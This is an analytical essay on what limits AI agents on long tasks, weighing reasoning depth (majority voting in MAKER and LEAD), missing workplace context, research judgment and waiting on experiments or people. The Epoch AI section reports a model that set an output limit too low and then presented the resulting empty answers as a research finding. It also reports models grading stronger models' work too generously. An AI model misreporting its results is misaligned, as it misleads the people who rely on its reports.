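The majority is therefore wrong on about 0.03% of steps, even if wrong answers always agree. The chain that a model can complete half the time grows from 69 steps to about 2,300, using three times the compute. To get the same gain without voting, a model would need about one and a half more nines of per-step reliability.

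| Error rate of one attempt | Error rate of the majority of three | Steps at 50% success, one attempt | Steps at 50% success, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 7 | 24 |
| 1% | 0.03% | 69 | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.0003% | 693 | 231,000 |

Voting helps most when models are already good at single steps, which is just the situation the argument assumes.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason before it answers. For each move, MAKER sent the model a separate request containing the rules, a strategy, the current position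 and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position.

For each move, MAKER sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because those were more likely to be wrong. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

If e is the error rate of one attempt and k is the required lead, the wrong answer wins with probability

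1 / (1 + ((1 − e)/e)ᵏ)

If each vote has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and MAKER requires a lead of three votes, it will choose the wrong move about once in a billion, even in the worst case where every wrong answer is the same. That gives it a 99.9% chance of completing about a million moves without an error. Without voting, the same model would almost certainly fail within the first ten thousand. The lead MAKER needs grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task twice as long costs only slightly more than twice as much.

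This kind of task therefore has an inexpensive substitute for reliability. A short conventional program is another, since it can solve the Towers of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, but chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a long plan. They gave MAKER the plan to separate execution from the insight needed to find a strategy.

MAKER's method requires someone to decide in advance where each step begins and ends, and what information the next one needs. Voting on larger pieces quickly becomes impractical. If a model errs on 1% of moves and each request covers 1,000 moves, only about one answer in 23,000 is completely right, and the cost rises by about the same factor. In a research project, the result of one experiment often determines the next step, so nobody can list the steps beforehand. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having models vote on how to divide a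 task, and report promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

Voting also requires a way to tell whether two answers agree. Puzzle moves are easy to compare, but two correct versions of a program may share hardly any lines. Another model could judge whether they are equivalent, but it would also make mistakes. If the judge accepts a wrong answer at 0.1% of steps, a chain with a 50% chance of success cannot exceed 693 steps, however many attempts the system makes. Software developers can often run tests instead, which is one reason voting and retries suit coding better than work without clear checks.

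### Errors that repeat

The voting calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps, but a tenth of those errors recur on every attempt, a majority vote of three has a 50% chance of completing about 560 steps, rather than 2,300. More voters cannot raise this above 693 steps.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues checked whether the model repeated its mistakes by asking GPT-4.1 mini for the same 10,000 moves twice. No move was wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two answers for a move were both wrong more often than expected by chance. Discarding answers that were long or badly formatted removed some of these shared errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the request between attempts so that the model does not keep making the same mistake.

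In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle on which the method fails because of repeated errors. In Checkers Jumping, two groups of n pieces swap places on a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in the MAKER experiment, the researchers gave models the strategy and asked for one move at a time. Error rates were near zero on most moves, but with at least 12 pieces on each side, OpenAI's o4-mini got a few moves wrong more than half the time.

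Taking more votes on a step makes an error more likely if the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If it gives that answer 60% of the time, accepting an answer only once it leads by three votes raises the chance of error to 77%. The mistake is permanent because the next request contains only the wrong position and nothing that would reveal the error. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

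Their own method, also called LEAD, asks the model for several separate answers at each step and accepts the answer if they all agree. Otherwise, the model works out the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it, and the method takes a vote among the results. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With this method, o4-mini could solve puzzles with up to 13 pieces on each side, or 195 moves, but with one move per request it failed on puzzles with more than 11 pieces per side.

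LEAD shows that a task can be divided too finely. Short requests keep earlier mistakes and irrelevant text from misleading the model, but they also remove information it could use to notice an error. Different models had trouble with different moves, so a vote among them might also help.

Better supporting software and human review are other substitutes, and neither requires voting. Chen and colleagues report that the limit on task length is often the harness, the software that runs a model in a loop, manages its memory and retries failed actions. A better harness lets the same model finish longer tasks. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became widely used despite their unreliability because people review what they write. But review takes human time, and an agent running without human help would have to do without it.

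### What would count against the argument

If depth is the binding constraint, tasks with the same number of dependent steps should have similar success rates. Large differences would mean that something other than the number of steps determines whether a model succeeds.

Khanal (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, found such differences between kinds of work when testing 10 open models on tasks of increasing length. As tasks got longer, scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. Chaining is a plausible explanation for the fall in software scores, but it can't easily explain why models lost about a quarter of the available score on even the shortest document tasks.

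A defender of the argument could reply that a longer document task, such as extracting dates from more invoices, may not require a longer chain of dependent steps. Khanal's results would then be consistent with depth limiting performance on the software tasks, but something else would have to limit performance on the document tasks.

The two puzzles avoid this problem because researchers can count the moves. The Towers of Hanoi with eight disks and Checkers Jumping with 15 pieces on each side both take 255 moves. In the Towers of Hanoi, Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. If its errors are independent, voting on each move until one answer leads by three votes should let it finish the eight-disk puzzle at least 85% of the time. In Checkers Jumping, the same approach fails well before 15 pieces. The model and the number of moves are the same, so the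 outcome depends on a few moves that the model usually gets wrong. This contradicts the premise that the model can already do every step in isolation.

Researchers could run a similar test on failed attempts at real projects by restoring the last correct state and giving it to a fresh copy of the model. If the copy usually finishes, the length of the chain probably caused the failure. If it keeps failing at the same point, the model lacks something that the step requires. Zhao's arithmetic experiment gave the first result, since Qwen3-8B became more accurate when it started the second half of a problem afresh. Checkers Jumping gave the second, because the models started every move from a correct position and still got some moves wrong most of the time. In a software project, the last correct state would be hard to find, since an early design mistake may cause no visible problem until much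 later.

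## The argument that knowledge and context bind first

When a fresh copy of a model keeps failing at the same point, it may lack a piece of knowledge. Making the hospital rota requires facts that a model can learn in training, such as the legal limit on a nurse's weekly hours. It also requires workplace context that perhaps nobody has written down, such as that Dev and Elena refuse to hand over to each other. The clerk who has made the rota for a year has also learned on the job which colleagues forget to report their leave, and remembers this when making the next one.

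Factual knowledge is where models are strongest, since they have read far more than any person and can look up the rest. The argument that knowledge limits models before reasoning does therefore depends mostly on context and learning. Valuable work requires a lot of context. People pick it up by doing the work, but models mostly cannot. If that is right, fewer reasoning errors would help little with such work, and time horizons could keep doubling on tasks that come with complete information while agents improved slowly at actual jobs.

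### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host who interviewed Karpathy, made the best-known version of this argument in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent many hours trying to get models to do small tasks for his podcast, such as rewriting transcripts and choosing clips, and rated the results about five out of ten. A new employee might start at that level but would improve over months of feedback and practice, whereas a model starts each session where it started the last one. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as well as people do.

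Sholto Douglas and his Anthropic colleague Trenton Bricken had told Patel a month earlier that companies could get around the problem by collecting data on each kind of office task and training models on it, even if algorithms stopped improving. Patel answered in December 2025 with the example of a biologist who has to recognise a certain type of cell on a slide. A developer could train a model to do that, but a human assistant learns it in the lab, without anyone building a training programme for every small part of the job. Patel expected AI companies to release early forms of continual learning in 2026, and thought matching people might take another 5 to 10 years.

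A test from mid-2026 supports him. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play a complex board game called Earthborne Rangers. By July there was little evidence that the models learned from experience.

New models partly make up for this. If error rates fall as fast as METR's time horizons grow, a company that replaces its model after a year gets one that makes a tenth as many errors, and few employees improve that much in that time. But the new model is better at what its developer trained it to do, and has no more information than the old one about how a particular office works.

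### What METR's tasks leave out

METR's measurements can't settle the question, because its tasks include the information needed to do them. METR makes them self-contained to be fair to both people and agents. Most real work, however, draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with existing code. The people METR times generally get the same instructions as the agents, so they also start with little context. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

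If a newcomer needs five hours to fix a bug and someone who knows the code needs one, an agent that fixes it has completed a five-hour task but replaced only one hour of the experienced person's work. If that ratio held for all tasks, a 40-hour horizon would be worth 8 hours of an experienced employee's time. This would push forecast dates back by about eight months at METR's latest pace, without changing the doubling time. The delay would grow if long projects depend more on context than short ones.

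Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, but Todd is reassured that they improved at a similar rate on them, which suggests that AI will eventually manage messy work, though later than tidier work. However, METR designed even its messier tasks to be self-contained, so that trend shows little about work where information is missing. Other benchmarks based on professional work have a similar limitation. For APEX-Agents, which Epoch AI describes, bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote tasks and supplied folders that typically contain many irrelevant files. An agent has to find the right file, but doesn't have to learn how a particular firm works.

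### Success rates inside OpenAI

Better evidence comes from agents working with a company's own code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how its researchers use such agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of delegated tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help in October, up from 23% in March. In the four-to-eight-hour range, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

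Both success and task length are estimates. OpenAI described its original method in a September report with the same main title. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI then excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and grouped the rest by how long it estimated they would take a person. It updated the method for the November figures. If it still excludes uncertain outcomes, those figures may leave out much of the work that has to meet unwritten standards.

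The September report also found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. The published counts do not show whether people were mostly supplying information that the agent could not have found, which would be strong evidence for the knowledge argument, or mostly correcting slips, which would favour the depth argument.

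Success also varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing serving code, which runs finished models for users. Missing knowledge is a plausible reason, since much of a company's serving code is private and specific to its own systems. But serving tasks may also be longer. If agents made errors at the same constant rate on both kinds of task, the whole gap would appear if serving tasks were about six times as long as monitoring tasks. OpenAI's figures for the two categories are therefore weak evidence about what limits agents.

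The figures for the two ranges of task length are more informative. The results in the table come from fitting METR's type of curve to these figures, treating each task as if it took the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.0-fold |
| Unaided success, 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.7-fold |
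| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At METR's latest pace, both horizons would have grown nearly fourfold in those seven months. The implied 50% horizon grew only somewhat more slowly, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because agents improved faster on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The ratio between the two horizons rose from about 4 to about 8, whereas a single constant error rate would keep it at 3.1.

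A flatter curve suggests that agents fail many tasks for reasons that have little to do with length. Missing context, impossible tasks and mistakes by the AI judge would all flatten the curve. The 80% horizons are also much less certain than the 50% ones, because they are far below two hours, where the data begin.

### Naam's comparison

The implied 80% horizon of 16 minutes matches the one underlying Naam's 33-fold gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's internal work. His ratio for Google was 41, and for the original *AI 2027* scenario his ratios were 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to score them, while real work is messier.

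The gap is smaller at the lower success rate of 50%. Faisal reported a 40-hour horizon for models such as GPT-6 Astra, about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's data.

Impossible tasks could account for much of the gap at 80% success. If 15% of the tasks in each range were impossible, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of about 33 minutes on the rest, which would halve Naam's ratio to 16. If 25% were impossible, the horizon would be 58 minutes and the ratio about 9. METR's tasks mostly avoid this problem because people have completed most of them.

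The choice of what to delegate could bias the figures in either direction. Researchers probably avoid giving agents tasks they expect the agents to fail, which raises the success rate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better task selection might explain part of the rise since March. But people also become more ambitious as agents improve, which would lower the success rate if their requests became harder than earlier requests of the same length. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, found that the share of individual users who had submitted a request equivalent to more than eight hours of human work rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year.

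Deriving the benchmark horizons from the ECI probably adds a much smaller error. A model's general score can differ from its score on the software work that METR mainly tests. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 166 on the ECI and 164 on a version limited to software engineering. OpenAI's models gained 11 ECI points in the six months to April 2026. At METR's latest pace, that is six to seven points for each doubling of the horizon, so a two-point difference changes the horizon by about a quarter.

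The ratios may also exaggerate the difference in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly flat curve between 2 and 30 minutes, the range that contains both of Naam's internal horizons. On such a curve, a slight drop in ability could cut a 30-minute horizon to 10 minutes. If internal work follows the same pattern, measuring the gap from 30 minutes would be fairer, and would reduce the ratios to about 18 for OpenAI and 12 for Google.

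The units may differ as well. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, while METR's times come from newcomers, part of the gap reflects how much faster experienced people work. If a quarter of the tasks were impossible and experienced people worked five times as fast, the remaining gap would be less than twofold. Both numbers are hypothetical, but neither is extreme, so the 33-fold ratio is not enough by itself to show that agents lack context.

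Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has published less detail about its internal use. The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from Anthropic, so both findings could be right if the company's models or methods are ahead.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI could examine failures more closely by testing models on its own staff's work. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job (*How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026). The AI failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

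*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) expanded this in October to six models and five categories of regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the researchers scored them by the standards they would apply to a human employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In November, newer models again fell short of that standard.

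If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten about once in 75 attempts, so a score of 65% does not mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automation. To meet all ten half the time, a model would have to meet each one 93% of the time. The average also leaves out some progress, because the researchers removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

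The failures that Hong and colleagues describe in detail do not seem to come simply from missing information. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the empty answers as a finding about the models. They were in its own results, so it could have discovered the cause without special knowledge of Epoch AI.

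Both failures fit Patel's argument better than the idea that models only need more context. A designer whose first chart is too cluttered gets comments and remembers them, and a researcher who once set a limit too low tends to check it next time. But the failures also fit the view that models lack judgment. To tell the two explanations apart, Epoch AI could correct a model's work, let it keep the comments, and see whether it does better on a new task of the same kind.

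### Missing knowledge as a search problem

Much of what an agent doesn't know about a company is written down somewhere, in old code, manuals or chat messages. If the agent can search these records and fit the results into its context window, the text it can work with at one time, a missing fact becomes one more step. Its chance of completing a chain of n steps is then

q × pⁿ

where p is its step reliability and q is the chance that it finds the right fact. On this reply, the knowledge argument is a special case of the depth argument, because searching is just another skill that has to be reliable.

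OpenAI's experience gives this reply some support. Its September report says staff find agents very good at fixing problems with internal research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for such problems saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in a main channel for technical help, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had gone instead. Fixing these problems takes workplace-specific knowledge that public training data would mostly lack. The agents' answers may be worse than those of colleagues, but they are good enough that people ask colleagues for help less often.

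A search can't help if the agent doesn't realise anything is missing. Astra had no reason to look up the right output limit once it mistook the empty answers for a result. The q in the formula must therefore include the chance that the agent starts searching at all, which could be low even for an agent that searches well.

Stored notes could carry lessons from one task to the next. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users used "skills", shared instructions for complex workflows. Every agent can use these instructions as soon as someone writes them, whereas a company has to train each new employee separately. But a person still has to notice the lesson and put it into words, as Patel's saxophone teacher did.

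Notes also make prompts longer, and a company's notes could run to many thousands of tokens. In Zhao's arithmetic experiment, even a small amount of extra text lowered step reliability.

Practice can reduce the number of steps in a task. An agent that works through a 20-step routine from notes, with 99% reliability at each step, will get it wrong 18% of the time. If training had turned the routine into a single step with the same reliability, the agent would fail only 1% of the time. Continual learning might therefore let models complete longer tasks even if their reasoning did not improve.

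Searching and note-taking help least with knowledge that nobody has written down. An agent making the rota could read every document in the hospital without learning that Dev and Elena refuse to hand over to each other. It would have to ask someone who knew, or find out from a complaint after publishing the rota.

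## The argument that judgment binds first

Suppose the agent making the hospital rota does find out that Dev and Elena refuse to hand over to each other. It can keep them apart by leaving a new nurse alone on Sunday nights, or put them together and hope they get used to it. Both rotas fit every clue, and no rule settles which is better. The hospital may learn the answer months later, when somebody resigns, but even then nobody can be sure the rota was the reason.

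Choosing a research direction calls for judgment, which means choosing well among options when feedback is late, hard to get or unclear. Feedback on a mathematical proof can be fast and clear, because a proof checker, a program that verifies every inference, can identify a faulty line within seconds. A research direction, by contrast, may take a year to fail, the failure may come from bad luck or poor execution rather than a bad choice, and the directions nobody tried give no feedback.

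A researcher who never makes a logical error but always picks unimportant questions would write correct papers that nobody needs. If one question in 20 matters, picking at random would make 5% of the researcher's projects worthwhile. A colleague who picks a good question half the time but botches 30% of projects would get a worthwhile result from 35% of them, seven times as many as from picking at random. More reasoning depth can't help the first researcher, who already makes no errors.

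Judgment also matters after the choice of question. Someone has to decide when to give up, and whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. One could count each of these choices as a step and a bad choice as a failed step. But later steps may never expose the mistake, so tests and retries do little to correct it. Taking a majority vote across several attempts also fails if the model prefers the same wrong option every time.

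### Training on what a program can check

The argument that judgment is the binding constraint rests largely on how developers train models. Reinforcement learning depends on quick, reliable scoring, so models can become much better at chaining steps on verifiable tasks while their judgment lags behind.

Measures of depth use the same kind of task. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that METR itself listed five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, the first of which is automatic scoring. A measure built on automatically scored tasks tracks the part of research that training improves fastest, so it would give too early a date for automating all of research. If horizons double every 3.6 months on verifiable tasks but every seven months on work that needs judgment, a forecaster who uses the faster pace for both would be 3.4 months too early for each doubling, or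 19 months over the 5.6 doublings from a working week to a working year.

Developers could have people or other models grade judgment, but unreliable grades slow learning down. Suppose that a better way of choosing raises the true success rate by 10 percentage points, and that the grader gives the right verdict with probability a, whether the work is good or bad. The grades then differ by only 2a − 1 times 10 points, and the number of attempts it takes to detect the difference is proportional to

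1 / (2a − 1)²

A grader who is right 75% of the time needs four times as many attempts as a perfect one, and a grader who is right 60% of the time needs 25 times as many. A developer can run that many attempts for tasks that take minutes, but hardly for research projects that take months.

The argument fails if skill on verifiable tasks carries over to everything else. Newsroom America reports that, for MIT Technology Review, the central question about METR's chart is how far this skill carries over.

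### METR's judgment tasks

Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* that the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues combined 222 tasks from Time Horizon 1.1 with 36 harder ones in 12 categories.

In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design evaluations of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful. Faisal still reports progress, saying that every model was "clearly below the bar" a year ago and that Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". That bar is evidently lower than METR's standard for an evaluation it would use.

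METR's staff know which evaluations they already have and what they need next, so some of the designs may have failed for lack of context. But that doesn't easily explain why, as Antipov reports, models preferred familiar tests with automatically checked answers even when METR specifically asked for a different kind. That preference looks more like a habit from training on such tests.

Models also had trouble grading other models' designs. Their scores agreed fairly well with the researchers' when the designs came from a weaker model, but were too high when the designs came from a model of similar or greater ability. On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus 5.5 rated some of GPT-6 Astra's work about 0.2 higher on average than a human expert did.

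This weakens an obvious remedy, training models on other models' grades. Random grading errors average out over enough attempts, but a consistent bias does not. Training against a generous grader would reward whatever it overrates. A research team that asked for a hundred designs and let a model pick the best would have the same problem.

Another task asked models to score critiques of philosophical arguments. METR compared the models' performance with an estimate of how closely experts' scores agree when the experts have a fixed time for analysis. The best models already exceed the estimate for five minutes, but no public model reaches the estimate for 15 minutes.

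The 5 to 15 minutes here and the 40 hours that the best models manage on METR's main tasks measure different things, so we can't conclude that the time horizon here is 160 to 480 times shorter. Fifteen minutes of a philosopher's attention draws on years of training, and matching other people's scores isn't the same as finishing a job. Agreement is also an imperfect test of judgment, because a model could learn what experts usually approve of without being able to tell when they are wrong.

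The contrast with technical work is clear even without a common unit. Antipov reports that METR often could not find experts able to beat the best models at programming and optimisation. In some long experiments on optimising machine-learning systems, models outperformed the specialists who took part. Such work is part of AI research, but each attempt can be judged by a number. The results therefore suggest that model performance depends more on whether a task can be scored quickly than on whether it counts as research or engineering.

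METR acknowledged that so few tasks can show only a little. Specialists estimated how long 31 of the 36 new tasks would take people, because having people do the work would have cost too much or required very rare skills. Faisal adds that the small number of judgment tasks makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

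A count of zero also doesn't show that a model never produces useful designs. If METR's staff had scored 20 designs and found none useful, the true share of useful ones could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 50 designs, it could be as high as 6%. A model that produced one useful evaluation in seven attempts would help a team that could recognise the good one.

### The "growing chasm"

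In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the stronger claim that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They object that most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks whose success is easy to verify. Their project, CRUX, gives agents long, messy tasks, including open-ended AI research. In its first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents wrote.

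Leading AI conferences reject most papers by people too, although the word "unambiguously" suggests that these rejections were not close. More importantly, a rejection at one date shows a gap but doesn't show that it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which would allow a comparison over time.

Whether the gap is growing also depends on how one measures it. Suppose that models have a horizon of 40 hours on verifiable tasks and 24 minutes on open-ended ones, and that both double every 3.6 months. A year later, the horizons are about 400 hours and 4 hours. The difference in hours has grown tenfold, but open-ended work is still two years behind. Forecasters could correct for that delay by adding two years to their dates, but a fixed correction would not work if the delay kept lengthening.

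The available evidence doesn't show which is happening. Faisal reports that the gap Naam found between forecasts and real work has roughly tripled since June. But real work differs from benchmarks in the context it requires as well as the judgment, and some of it is easy to verify. Models improved from "clearly below" to "borderline above" on METR's evaluation-design task over the past year, but nobody can convert that change into hours to compare it with the growth of time horizons. Kapoor welcomed METR's open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them, but told MIT Technology Review that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

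Epoch AI's tests on its own work also found a gap, though a somewhat different one from the dull researcher's. Hong and colleagues found that models could propose promising research directions, not just dull questions, but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out. Proposing directions is still easier than choosing among them, since a list of ten good ones leaves open which deserves the next six months.

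### Predicting which ideas will work

Researchers can test one part of research taste by asking models about experiments whose results are already known. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a model sees a research goal, defined by a set of benchmarks, and two competing ideas, and has to say which idea did better. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance, even with an agent that looked up relevant papers for them. A system the researchers built for the task was right 63.6% of the time. They concluded that models need the right method to bring out this ability.

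A year later, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) presented a much larger set of training examples. The researchers used papers and scores from 724 public leaderboards to make 11,488 pairs of ideas, each with a known winner. They trained small models, with 8 billion parameters each, on these pairs to predict the winner before anyone runs the experiment.

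These studies weaken the claim that judgment cannot be trained. A developer can check an idea immediately against the results of an old experiment instead of waiting months for a new one. This only works for questions that someone has already answered, but AI research produces many of those.

The studies test something narrower than research taste. Both ideas in a pair aim at the same goal, and a benchmark score decides the winner. A researcher who always picks dull questions could get every pair right, because someone else has chosen the question. Ideas from published work are also an unrepresentative sample, since researchers rarely publish the ones that failed completely.

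### Judgment as many small inferences

A defender of the depth argument can deny that judgment is a separate ability. To choose between two experiments, a researcher estimates what each would cost, recalls how similar ones turned out, and works out what each possible result would imply. Each of these is a small inference. On this view, a model that could make thousands of them without error would choose well, so greater depth would improve judgment.

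IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining vastly more moves, although it judged positions much more crudely than a grandmaster does. But chess has exact rules and a clear result, whereas a researcher cannot find out by calculation what an unexplored field contains.

The o3 result also counts against this reply. o3 reasons at length before it answers, so if more inference were enough, it should have done at least slightly better than guessing. It is an old model now, and newer ones may do better, but the researchers got their improvement from a specially built system.

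Even if judgment consists of small inferences, they need not form a chain. Suppose that nine independent considerations bear on a choice between two projects, and each points to the better project 60% of the time. Following the majority gives the right answer 73% of the time, because errors partly cancel. If the nine were instead steps in a chain that all had to be right, the chance of success would be 1%. A model could therefore become much better at weighing considerations without completing longer chains, and a measure of reasoning depth would not capture the improvement.

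### Judgment that arrives later

Another reply is that judgment is improving like other abilities, but researchers started measuring it later. METR's time horizons cover models going back to 2019, while its report on evaluation design compares today's models only with those of a year ago. Over that year, the best models went from clearly inadequate to borderline at designing evaluations, and on philosophical critiques they already do better than experts given five minutes.

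If this is right, depth could serve as a leading indicator of judgment, provided the delay between them is steady and known. Moving from the level of a five-minute expert to a 15-minute one takes 1.6 doublings of human time, or about six months at METR's latest estimate of the pace on verifiable tasks and 11 months at its original estimate. There is no evidence yet that judgment improves at either pace, and Newsroom America reports that Putz expects trends on judgment tasks to remain hard to establish.

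The two labels from the evaluation-design task can't show how fast performance improved. A model is labeled below the bar whether it falls just short or far short, so the move to "borderline above" could reflect a large advance or a modest one.

### Many experiments in place of good choices

Good judgment also matters less when experiments are cheap and a company can run many of them, because a company that can try every idea doesn't need to know in advance which will work.

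The 63.6% accuracy lets us roughly compare the value of judgment with that of experiments. If the quality of ideas and a predictor's scores both follow bell curves, the scores of a predictor that picks the better of two ideas 63.6% of the time have a correlation of about 0.41 with the ideas' true quality. The table shows what different strategies achieve with ten ideas, assuming that an experiment reveals exactly how good an idea is. The 75% predictor is hypothetical.

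| Strategy | Experiments run | Expected quality of the chosen idea (standard deviations above average) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one at random | 1 | 0 |
| Pick the favourite of a 63.6% predictor | 1 | 0.64 |
| Pick the favourite of a 75% predictor | 1 | 1.09 |
| Try two at random, keep the better | 2 | 0.56 |
| Try five at random, keep the best | 5 | 1.16 |
| Try all ten, keep the best | 10 | 1.54 |

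The predictor is therefore worth about one extra experiment, which a company with plenty of computing power might easily run. But trying 100 ideas instead of ten takes ten times the computing power and raises the expected quality of the best idea by only about one standard deviation. The assumption that an experiment reveals an idea's quality also holds best for verifiable work. A company that ran a hundred open-ended projects would still have to decide which results mattered, and Opus 5.5's generous grades suggest that models can't yet be trusted to do that.

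Recent events at Anthropic support this reply to some extent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's investigation as finding no bottleneck that would stop progress there from accelerating further. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that AI is already much better at AI research than Davidson had realised, and that additional research labour roughly doubled progress without being held back by the cost of experiments. If weak judgment were already the binding constraint, improving everything else should have had little effect on progress.

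However, the evidence is ambiguous. METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. People at Anthropic may also still supply most of the judgment. If so, the doubling shows how far AI can speed up research with human direction, whereas a superhuman AI researcher would have to work without that direction.

A limit of this kind would be hard to see at first. Suppose that choosing directions and interpreting results takes a fifth of a research team's time, and that AI speeds up only the other four fifths. If that work goes x times as fast, the team as a whole goes

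1 / (0.2 + 0.8/x)

times as fast. A doubling requires x to be only about 2.7. With x at 10, the team would be 3.6 times as fast, and no value of x would take it past five. At a doubling, the team would already spend 40% of its time on judgment, up from 20%, while its overall progress still looked unobstructed.

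## The argument that interaction with the world binds first

A research team can also be slow because it is waiting for something. The clerk who makes the hospital rota may know every rule and choose well between two versions, but must still wait for Farid to agree to work on Friday, and better reasoning won't make him answer sooner.

Some steps in a project depend on running an experiment, getting someone's agreement, or using money or equipment that someone else controls. On this view, such steps will hold AI systems back even when their reasoning, knowledge and judgment are good enough for the rest of the project.

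Suppose a project needs 40 day-long experiments, each of which depends on the result of the last. The project will take at least 40 days, however fast a model thinks. A model that reasons better might need only 20 experiments, because it can rule out some possibilities beforehand and makes fewer mistakes in setting up the rest, but it would still need at least 20 days. The time saved by better reasoning therefore depends largely on how many experiments it can make unnecessary.

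Measures of reasoning depth provide little evidence about whether interaction with the world binds first. LongCoT's problems can be solved from the text of the question alone, and an agent can finish METR's self-contained tasks without anyone else's permission.

### The arithmetic of partial speed-up

The ceiling on a team whose judgment AI can't speed up is an example of Amdahl's law, from computer science. The law also applies to time spent waiting for experiments or other people. If coding takes half of research time and AI speeds up nothing else, making coding ten times as fast makes research 1.8 times as fast. Making coding a hundred times as fast raises that to 1.98, and even infinitely fast coding would only double the speed of research, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

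The limit on overall speedup is one divided by the share of work that stays slow. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) uses an economic model to explore similar limits across the sciences. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, research output in statistics and computer science would about double with AI's current abilities, and would be at most 15 to 16 times as high if AI did every non-physical stage. Anthropic presents these figures as scenarios based on assumptions, not as forecasts. Under Amdahl's law, a 16-fold limit would mean about 6% of the work still went at its old pace.

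Researchers can change their mix of coding and other work when code becomes easy to produce. Instead of spending a week deciding which of five programs to write, they can have AI write all five and see which works best. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this change because it is based on a fixed mix.

### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who criticised the AI Futures Project's model, tried to estimate how much this matters using a figure Anthropic published. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024.

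Such an increase makes no sense if research needs code and other work in a fixed ratio and coding used to take half of researchers' time. Even if coding became instant, researchers could only double their other work, so they would need only twice as much code. Either extra code can partly replace other work, or much of the new code has little value.

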